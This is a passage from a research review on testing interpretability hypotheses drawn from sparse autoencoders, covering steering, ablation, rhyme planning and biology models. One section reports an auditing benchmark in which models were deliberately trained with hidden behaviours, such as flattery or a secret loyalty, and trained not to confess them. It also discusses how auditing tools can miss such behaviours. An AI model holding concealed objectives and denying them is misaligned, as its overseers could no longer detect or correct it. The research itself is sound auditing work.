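Steering can also make a combined direction look like a single feature. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, steering with the dictionary's "blue square" latent would make the network represent a blue square, as the label predicts, even though the network has no "blue square" feature. Guo and colleagues say they do not answer the broader question of whether a latent is the sole mechanism behind a behaviour, or is necessary or sufficient for it.

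### Stronger pushes

Researchers often steer well beyond the range where the gradient is a good approximation, and a label that fits at one strength may not fit at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a latent in Gemma-2-2B whose label mentioned the disclaimers that chatbots make about being an AI. Without steering, 97% of the model's answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer, and 6% used a collective "we". After they subtracted a moderate multiple of the latent's direction, 61% contained a disclaimer and 100% used "we". The text was as varied as before, so damage to the model does not explain the change.

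Nobody would have predicted the "we" from the label. But it did not simply replace the disclaimers, since at least 61% of the answers must have contained both.

A similar latent in Qwen3-1.7B gave a less clear result. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added its direction, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 87.5% to 34%, although it should have risen. At double the strength, no answers had disclaimers. At the lower strength, the model wrote about contemplation and the nature of thought, but only 12 of its 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. A check of 50 latents in Qwen found no other clear case. So the label that fits a latent can change with steering strength, but nobody has shown that this is common.

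Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that such a label describes when the latent is active and does not capture its causal effect. But the label might still be right about the latent's effect in ordinary use. The steering vector added to Qwen was about a third as long as a typical activation at that layer, which may put the model in states that no normal text produces. A steering result at a single strength is therefore weak evidence for or against a label.

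### Latents that stand in for each other

Ablating one latent at a time can miss structure that appears only when several are ablated together. Guo and colleagues came across an example when Gemma named Italy's main language. For two different sets of ten latents, the summed gradient predictions implied that ablating the whole set would make "Italian" more likely, but ablating it made "Italian" less likely.

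Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied the joint effects of three latents in Qwen, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder about the cosmos. Their directions were close to perpendicular. The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup after the researchers subtracted any one of the directions at a moderate strength. When they subtracted all three at that strength, it produced the heading "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and filled the recipe with codes such as "Vc. 100+". They describe the latents as individually replaceable but jointly necessary.

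Subtracting three directions changes the activation more than subtracting one, and this larger change might have explained the damage. The researchers therefore compared edits of about the same overall length.

| What they subtracted | Answers containing placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| All three latents | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy latent alone, at twice the strength | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
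| Five other sets of three latents | 0 of 360 |

The comparison with random directions shows that the size of the change alone does not produce the codes. The other sets of three latents are a better control because they were also active on ordinary instructions. When they were subtracted, 8–54% of answers failed by a standard measure of degenerate text, compared with 4% for the original three. Subtracting the original three differs in the kind of damage it causes.

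Even this difference may be smaller than it looks. One of the patterns that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen counted was "Vc." followed by a number, which appeared in the tomato soup recipe. A measure that closely matches the outputs of one condition will tend to favour that condition. Seven answers out of 72 are also weak evidence that the latents are necessary.

Still, the result is a reason for caution about single ablations, since anyone who tested the three latents separately might have concluded that the model needed none of them. It also doesn't settle whether the latents represent three separate features that can replace each other or one feature that occupies three dimensions, because subtracting all three removes the same part of the activation in either case.

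### Fifteen dictionaries for one model

A study of an astronomical model suggests that steering can't identify a model's units, because dictionaries that steer well don't necessarily have anything in common. The model, AION-1, estimates the properties of galaxies from telescope images and survey catalogue data, including a map of where the survey's software detected an object. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) moved this map by 25 pixels without changing the image, and AION-1's estimate of a galaxy's brightness changed by a median of 79%.

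Kendiukhov tried to undo the error by adding a vector to AION-1's internal activations. The simplest vector was a difference in means, the average activation with the correct map minus the average with the displaced one. Others came from principal component analysis (PCA) and from 15 SAEs that differed in dictionary size, sparsity and random seed. For each SAE, Kendiukhov combined the latents most selective for a correct map. All the vectors had the same length.

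| Source of the vector | Share of the lost brightness restored |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| Least effective SAE | 26.0% |
| Median SAE | 52.2% |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
| PCA | 68.1–73.4% |
| Most effective SAE | 74.7% |

Every SAE beat the random direction, so each had learned something relevant. But three SAEs that differed only in their seed restored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5% of the brightness. Reconstruction quality did not predict which SAEs steered well. The SAE that reconstructed the activations best, leaving 2.3% of their variation unexplained, restored 53.5% of the brightness. The one that steered best left 6.7% unexplained, and only about a tenth of its latents were ever active.

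The comparison may understate what SAEs can do. Kendiukhov chose latents by their activity, and the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that choosing them by gradient would have worked better. Difference in means also had an advantage, because it is computed directly from the contrast that the test measures. The comparison also covers only one target at one layer of one model.

PCA's success is more informative about a model's units than the SAEs' failures are. Only one SAE beat PCA with the same number of components, yet few people regard principal components as a model's features. Similarly, the partly random dictionaries in the previous section edited facts about as well as trained ones. A direction can therefore be useful for controlling a model's behaviour without being one of the parts into which the model divides its work.

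### The rhyming couplet

The best-known causal test of a hypothesis from a sparse dictionary uses the couplet from the first section. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising such a line, where the model chooses one word after another and finds a rhyme when it reaches the end, from planning it, where the model chooses the last word first and writes towards it.

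The researchers' dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million sparse units that describe the computations in a model's layers. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?* that the early signs of "rabbit" appeared at the line break. Units for "habit" were also active there.

The researchers then changed the activations at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" units, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison with a starving animal disappeared along with the rabbit, so the edit affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme. When they injected a unit for a word that did not fit, such as "green", the line often ended with that word. They found units for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that injected words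 appeared in 70% of a sample of 25 poems, and that the edits had no effect at other positions.

These results are good evidence that the model prepares a rhyme in advance. Injecting "green" shows that the model can use a signal for a planned rhyme, but suppressing "rabbit" is more informative here because it shows that the model was already using one.

### Planning without a dictionary

Researchers have since found evidence of planning without using a dictionary, although in other models. Maar and colleagues took the average activation on lines with one rhyme sound, subtracted the average on lines with another, and steered with the difference. This changed the rhyme in all 23 open models they tested. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in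 a golden light".

To check that the earlier words in the second line set up the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Even without the first line to rhyme with, the model produced a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance would predict.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced the whole activation at one position with the activation from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the line break in layer 33 produced the other couplet's rhyme in 63% of samples, though from only five pairs of couplets. The same swap had almost no effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models they tested. A classifier could predict the upcoming rhyme from the activation at the line break in those models too, but the models did not use that information. They relied on the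 last word of the first line, and swapping the activation there did change the rhyme.

A model that keeps attending to the last word of the first line might be improvising its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore call something planning only if an internal representation causes the model both to produce the planned word and to write a context that suits it. They found that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters often identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom write towards it. Maar and colleagues found at least some writing towards the rhyme in every model. The two groups measured this differently, so they may disagree only about how much is enough to count.

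The claim that models plan rhymes therefore does not depend on the transcoder's units for support, and this planning seems to vary between models. None of these later studies examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they make Anthropic's interpretation more plausible.

### Is "rabbit" one unit?

Experiments that don't use the dictionary provide less evidence about the plan's form. Swapping a whole activation transfers everything the model represents at that position, so it cannot show how the plan divides into parts. The rhyme vectors average over many words with the same sound. Only the transcoder experiments use "rabbit" as a unit, and that unit comes from the transcoder.

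Alternatively, the model may represent the sound and the meaning of the last word separately. "Rabbit" would then combine an "-abbit" sound with something like "small, hungry animal", and the transcoder would have one unit for the combination because the two parts so often occur together. Suppressing that unit would weaken both parts, but the model could still recover the sound from "grab it" in the first line and might well write "habit", which shares it. A separate unit for each word would also explain why the model wrote "habit", because suppressing "rabbit" would leave "habit" as the next strongest candidate.

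The same problem arises in simpler cases. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". Ablating the units for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it more likely, but boosting random units did not. This is good evidence that the model anticipates the noun when it chooses the article. But the article depends only on whether the noun begins with a vowel sound. The experiment would have had the same result if the model had represented that property separately and the transcoder had merged it with the rest of "accountant".

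Jacopin shows that the units researchers find can depend on the dictionary they use. For Gemma 2 2B, a transcoder with about 426,000 units had units for groups of rhyming words, while one with 2.5 million units had separate units for 209 individual words. Jacopin suppressed the units for the natural rhyme and injected one for a different rhyme. With the smaller transcoder, this raised the probability of "around" in the best case from about one in 20 million to 48%. With the larger one, the best result was 52%, for "black". Because steering worked with both kinds of unit, its success doesn't establish whether Gemma plans in rhyme groups or in single words.

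However, this success was easy to achieve. Jacopin chose each unit by the word its direction most promotes in the output, and the edits worked only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model wrote the word. Unsurprisingly, a direction that promotes "black" makes "black" more likely as the next word. A correction in July 2026 adds that the same edits at the line break have no effect in these small models. The experiments are therefore much weaker evidence of planning than Anthropic's, which changed a word that the model wrote several words later. They still show that two ways of dividing up the same model can pass the same test.

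Maar and colleagues came closer to comparing units for single words with units for rhyme sounds. They steered with a vector for one word, "night" as against "light", and found a weaker effect than with vectors for a rhyme sound. The single-word vector changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. If so, Claude could have a "rabbit" unit. But "night" and "light" rhyme, so the vector between them may have been shorter than the vector between two rhyme sounds, which could explain the weaker effect.

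Interventions can show that a direction affects the output without showing that it is the right unit of analysis. Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish a component's effect from its role.

### Comparing rival units

To test the unit, researchers would need to edit the model along directions from a rival decomposition and look for a case where the two accounts predict different outputs. Kendiukhov's study met the first requirement by comparing vectors of the same length from several decompositions. But every vector was meant to restore the brightness, so the results rank the vectors by how well they steer the model and do not test different accounts of how AION-1 represents a detection.

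Rhymes allow a different prediction. Suppose a researcher wants a model to plan the word "fight" without using any line that ends in "fight". The researcher estimates a direction for the sound from lines that end in "kite", "white" and "height", and a direction for the meaning from lines that end in "war", "battle" and "punch", then adds both directions at the line break of an unrelated couplet.

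If the model represents sound and meaning separately, the edit supplies both parts of "fight", and the probability of "fight" should rise more than that of any other word. If each planned word has its own unit, nearly perpendicular to the rest, the edit contains a little of the units for six other words and none of the unit for "fight", so the probability of one of those six should rise most. The test resembles the one with weekdays, in which a map fitted on two days was used to predict the other five.

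If the model writes freely, adding "war" and "battle" might make the line violent, and the model could then arrive at "fight" by improvising, which would spoil the test. The researcher should therefore supply the rest of the line, using the same neutral words in every condition, and measure only the probability of the last word.

Someone who believes in word units could reply that units for similar words point in similar directions, so the edit would also partly activate the unit for "fight". To test this, the researcher can take the dictionary's "rabbit" direction, subtract everything that lies along the sound and meaning directions, and steer with what remains. If "rabbit" is more than a combination of sound and meaning, steering with the remainder should still make "rabbit" more likely. Otherwise, it should have no more effect than steering with a random direction of the same length.

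| Edit at the line break | Prediction if each word has its own unit | Prediction if sound and meaning are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the dictionary's "rabbit" direction | "habit" | "habit" |
| Add the sound and meaning of "fight", using only other words | One of the other words (or "fight", if similar words have similar units) | "fight" |
| Add the "rabbit" direction without its sound and meaning | "rabbit" | No more effect than a random direction |

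Researchers have done the experiment in the first row. A positive result in the third row would be harder to interpret than a negative one, because an imperfect estimate of the sound or the meaning would leave some of it in the remainder.

The edits must have the same length, and the researcher should fix that length beforehand. In Kendiukhov's study, even a random direction restored 48% of the lost brightness at higher strengths, so a strong enough edit can make almost any direction look effective. Before running the experiment, the researcher could compute the gradients that Guo and colleagues recommend, to check that the predicted effects are large enough to detect. Repeating the third edit with dictionaries from several seeds would also be sensible.

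The choice of model matters too, since a model that doesn't use the rhyme information at the line break would give a null result under both accounts. Gemma-3-27B is a reasonable candidate. Ma and Rui found that it does use this information, and it was also the model that Maar and colleagues steered more successfully towards a single word.

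## Evidence from predictions that do not mention the dictionary

Researchers need to compare rival units only when their claim is about units. They can restate many other hypotheses from a dictionary as predictions about texts, proteins or a model's answers, which anyone can check without an SAE. Movva and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on fresh headlines. Similar checks in other fields have had mixed results, and some depended on the dictionary more than their wording suggests.

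### "I hope it is correct"

Developers usually finish training a language model on prompts paired with good responses, and the model can pick up unintended habits from these examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a search for such habits in Tulu-3, an open model based on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers ran 10,000 of Tulu-3's training examples through a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of 65,536 latents were active on each prompt and each response.

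They then looked for pairs of latents that occurred together surprisingly often, one in the prompt and one in the response. Their measure was normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)},$$

where $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ are the shares of examples with each latent and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both. It is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always occur together. If a latent for lists is active on 4% of prompts, a latent for hope on 3% of responses, and both on 2.5% of examples, the NPMI is about 0.82. The researchers ignored pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because nobody would be surprised to find them together.

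There are billions of possible pairs, so many high scores mean little. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post by Nick and Lily about the method, reports that candidates often come from poor labels or from a single token that activates both latents, so someone has to read the texts. One strange pairing linked latents for maths, lists and LaTeX (a typesetting language) in prompts with latents for "hope" in responses. Many responses to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which explained the pairing.

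Further comparisons yielded five properties of prompts that might trigger the sentence "I hope it is correct", including having several parts and featuring a character. The prediction is that Tulu-3 will write the sentence more often when a prompt has these properties. The researchers tested Tulu-3 on new prompts they had written to vary in all five. It wrote the sentence less often for single-part questions without a character. Problems with several parts and a character triggered it even when they were about coding. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares Tulu-3's base model, never wrote it.

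Anyone can repeat this test by writing new prompts and checking the answers for five words. Using new prompts removes selection dependence, and checking for words removes measurement dependence. Some vocabulary dependence remains, because the five properties came from the search. For example, a problem with several parts and a character is usually long, and length might be the real trigger. Comparing long single-part problems with short multi-part ones would show whether it is.

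The researchers also found how the sentence got into the training data. The paper on the dataset's construction mentions a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the examples. A language model they had asked to look for correlations in the data missed this one. The SAE was useful here, although counting repeated phrases might have worked too.

### Models with planted behaviours

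Nobody knows which habits the search missed in Tulu-3. Auditing games avoid this problem because the organisers know what they trained into the model. In 2025 Marks and colleagues held one in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. But one objective in one model is little evidence of how often a method works. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess to them.

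The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, usually with one additional tool, and then made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a language model judged any of the ten to be right. The auditor did 16 runs per model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

The SAE tool gave the agent the most active latents on 50 general questions, after filtering out positions in the text where the latents had no common theme. It helped little with any type of model. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another language model write many openings for the audited model to continue.

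This is a failure of the dictionary and the agent together. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence that the agent neglected, mistook for noise or did not turn into a hypothesis. The SAE was also trained on the ordinary Llama 3.3, before the extra training, so it may have lacked suitable latents. And 50 general questions might never cover a subject such as AI regulation.

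None of the three dependences affects the scoring, because the organisers chose the behaviours in advance and described them in ordinary words. However, the benchmark tests a way of finding hypotheses. It nearly provides the record that Bayes's theorem requires before the source of a hypothesis can count as evidence. But one correct prediction in ten is enough for a success, so fewer than 4% of the predictions could be true even with a success rate of 35.5%.

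### Missing labels in protein databases

Biologists train language models on proteins by treating amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as words. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on one such model, ESM-2. One latent was active on a single amino acid within the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed database. This suggested that the remaining protein also contains a Nudix box, which Swiss-Prot had failed to label. Simon and Zou looked the protein up in another database, InterPro, which listed a Nudix motif for it.

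Simon and Zou found a missing label for another type of protein region, the peptidase S1 domain, in the same way. A third latent suggested where certain enzymes bind other molecules, but no database could confirm this, and they say it needs further work.

Anyone can look up the InterPro entry without using the latent, so the check has no measurement dependence. ESM-2 learned from sequences alone, so it could not have copied the label. But InterPro also recognises motifs largely by comparing sequences, so if a stretch of protein resembled a Nudix box but did not work as one, ESM-2 and InterPro might both be wrong, and only a laboratory experiment would reveal the error.

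It is also unclear how many unlabelled proteins Simon and Zou looked up before choosing their examples. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) goes beyond isolated examples and identifies at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by structure. The method compares the three-dimensional shapes of the regions where a latent is active. The shapes are additional evidence, but the measurement still depends partly on the latent, which determines which regions to compare.

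Claims about what ESM-2 itself represents are less secure, partly because Simon and Zou adapted their scoring to the latents. One latent was active on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It had no false positives but covered only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, which would give it an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the latent was active anywhere in it, which raised the score to 1. This is sensible if the latent marks the whole domain, but a latent that tracks only a two-position pattern would get the same score. The missing Nudix label does not depend on this scoring method.

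### A virus detector that worked in some genomes

When a latent is active where a database has no label, someone has to check whether the database is incomplete, as a test of the DNA model Evo 2 shows. Evo 2's developers had reported a latent associated with prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into the genomes of bacteria. If that interpretation is right, the latent should locate prophages in bacteria generally.

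In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active on the prophages and almost nowhere else. In others it was noisy throughout or active mainly outside the prophages. After smoothing the signal, they scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. The latent scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional program scored about 0.79.

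The latent carries a lot of information about prophages, but a biologist who relied on its label in a new genome could easily be misled. The test has to use the latent's activations, since the claim is about where the latent is active, but the verified locations come from a separate source. The classifier is another way to read the same model, and it did slightly better than the latent.

Lindsey and colleagues then examined every region that at least two of their models had flagged as a prophage but the reference data had not. They judged 22 of these 305 regions to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible viruses. The other 191 had only weak signs of a virus, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA or were unlikely to be viral. The reference data were therefore incomplete, but missing labels explained only a minority of the unmatched flags. These flags came from various models, so the proportion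 may differ for a single latent. Still, a count like this would make the Nudix example more informative.

### Genes without their regulators

A study of gene regulation produced a clearer failure. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, extracted 82,525 latents from the 18 layers of Geneformer, a model trained on the gene activity of about 30 million human cells. About half of the latents matched known biological categories. Some matched the targets of particular transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, which might suggest that Geneformer had learned which factors control which genes.

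If so, suppressing a factor in real cells should change Geneformer's representation of the genes that the factor controls. Kendiukhov used cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time, including 48 transcription factors with known targets. Suppression changed the activity of at least one latent for 92 of 100 genes. But the changed latents matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors, about 6%, which is below Kendiukhov's 30% criterion for success.

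To check whether the SAE was the problem, Kendiukhov trained another on a wider range of tissues. This time 5 of the 48 factors passed, but none of the original three did, which looks more like chance than improvement. The list of known targets is incomplete, so the test may have missed some correct matches.

Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer. The cell experiments do not depend on the dictionary, but the test measures Geneformer's response through latents, so the measurement still does. Geneformer might represent regulation in a form that neither SAE captured. Better evidence for this conclusion comes from tests of what such models predict. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a study in which models of this type did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of changes to cells.

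### Plain words and dependent tests

A test of a hypothesis stated in plain words can still depend on the dictionary. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play the negotiation board game Diplomacy. They used an SAE to find behaviours that changed during training, then grouped related latents into hypotheses about, for example, the model correcting itself mid-thought or speaking like Napoleon.

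Three language models, acting as judges, each picked the earlier of two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, both with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Of 29 grouped hypotheses, 26 made the judges significantly more accurate.

The judges did not use the SAE, but one of the two passages in each comparison was chosen because the latents were active on it. A judge who knew the hypothesis could look for the passage with the pattern. The same hypothesis could be much less helpful on randomly chosen passages, since most of them might not contain the pattern. The passages also came from the training run that had suggested the hypotheses, so both measurement dependence and selection dependence remain.

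When people used the hypotheses for a practical task, the results were worse. Yan and colleagues report that even hypotheses that seemed interesting and helpful could be "worse than useless", although some from the SAE did help. They also added advice to an untrained player's instructions, and the player's score rose by 14.2%. The game score is an independent measure, but a comparison with other additions of similar length would be needed to show whether the content of the advice mattered.

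### What the dictionary leaves out

Even when the test is fully independent, researchers who start from a dictionary get their question from it, along with much of their wording and often the rival explanations they consider. This is the most serious remaining objection to relying on independent checks.

In the Diplomacy study, Yan and colleagues also had a language model summarise whole games and suggest hypotheses, one of which was that the player proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. Only 3 of these 14 hypotheses helped the judges. But the judges saw passages of 250 tokens, while a game runs to about 50,000, so a passage will rarely contain both the proposal and signs of the planned attack. SAE latents respond to short stretches of text, so a test on short passages suits them. The poor result for the summaries may partly reflect the length of the passages used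 in the test.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that every instrument makes some things easier to notice than others. Bright objects are easier to see through a telescope, and people who read transcripts notice what they already have words for. Defenders can also say that incomplete findings can still be correct. Tulu-3 does write "I hope it is correct" in response to certain prompts, even if the dictionary missed other behaviours.

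The reply works for claims like that one. It is weaker for explanations, because the true explanation may be a rival that was left out. If length triggers the sentence in Tulu-3, then characters and multiple parts do not, even though they predict it well. Critics can still test such a rival without the dictionary, as with the headlines.

The reply fails when researchers draw conclusions from finding nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that would find the behaviour 58% of the time if it were there and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers the chance to 4.5%. But if the method relies on a dictionary with no latent for the behaviour, finding nothing leaves the chance at 10%, and the auditor may not know whether the dictionary has such a latent.

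Such gaps may not be random. The researchers who studied Tulu-3 found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in their dictionary. They suggest that Goodfire, the company that released the dictionary, had removed many harmful features. If so, an auditor who searched the labels for signs of harmful behaviour would be searching a list from which Goodfire had already removed some of those signs.

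Using several sources of hypotheses helps if they miss different things. In comparisons between models, hypotheses from SAEs tended to be about specific properties, such as asking clarifying questions, while those from language models were about broader ones, such as flawed reasoning. Researchers could pool the hypotheses and test each one on passages long enough for either kind of pattern to appear.

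### Why internal computation is harder

The successful checks all used evidence that could be observed without dividing up a network, such as a sentence in an answer or an entry in a database. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence for hypotheses about the outside world, using new datasets or experiments that don't depend on the interpretability analysis or, ideally, on the model. But testing a claim about how a model computes requires the model, and different internal arrangements often predict the same behaviour.

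Suppose Tulu-3 writes "I hope it is correct" in 10% of answers to single-part problems without a character, 30% if the problem has either several parts or a character, and 50% if it has both. Tulu-3 might have one feature for parts and another for characters, each adding 20 percentage points. Or it might have a single feature for typical school word problems, which is half as strong when only one of the two properties is present. Both accounts predict these figures, so testing more prompts of the same four kinds would measure the figures more precisely but wouldn't show which account is right.

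A model's accurate behaviour can suggest the wrong mechanism. Posner and colleagues describe experiments by Vafa and colleagues in which models accurately predicted the paths of planets but had not learned Newtonian mechanics. They conclude more generally that interpretability researchers interpret the model rather than the world.

Rival mechanisms sometimes predict different behaviour. For example, a model that plans a rhyme can behave differently from one that improvises it. But behaviour alone is unlikely to settle finer questions about the units that make up the plan. An auditing game could address such questions if the organisers planted a mechanism as well as a behaviour. They might build some networks with a separate feature for each weekday and others with one circular variable, make sure that all of them answer calendar questions equally well, and ask teams with SAEs to tell the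 two kinds apart.
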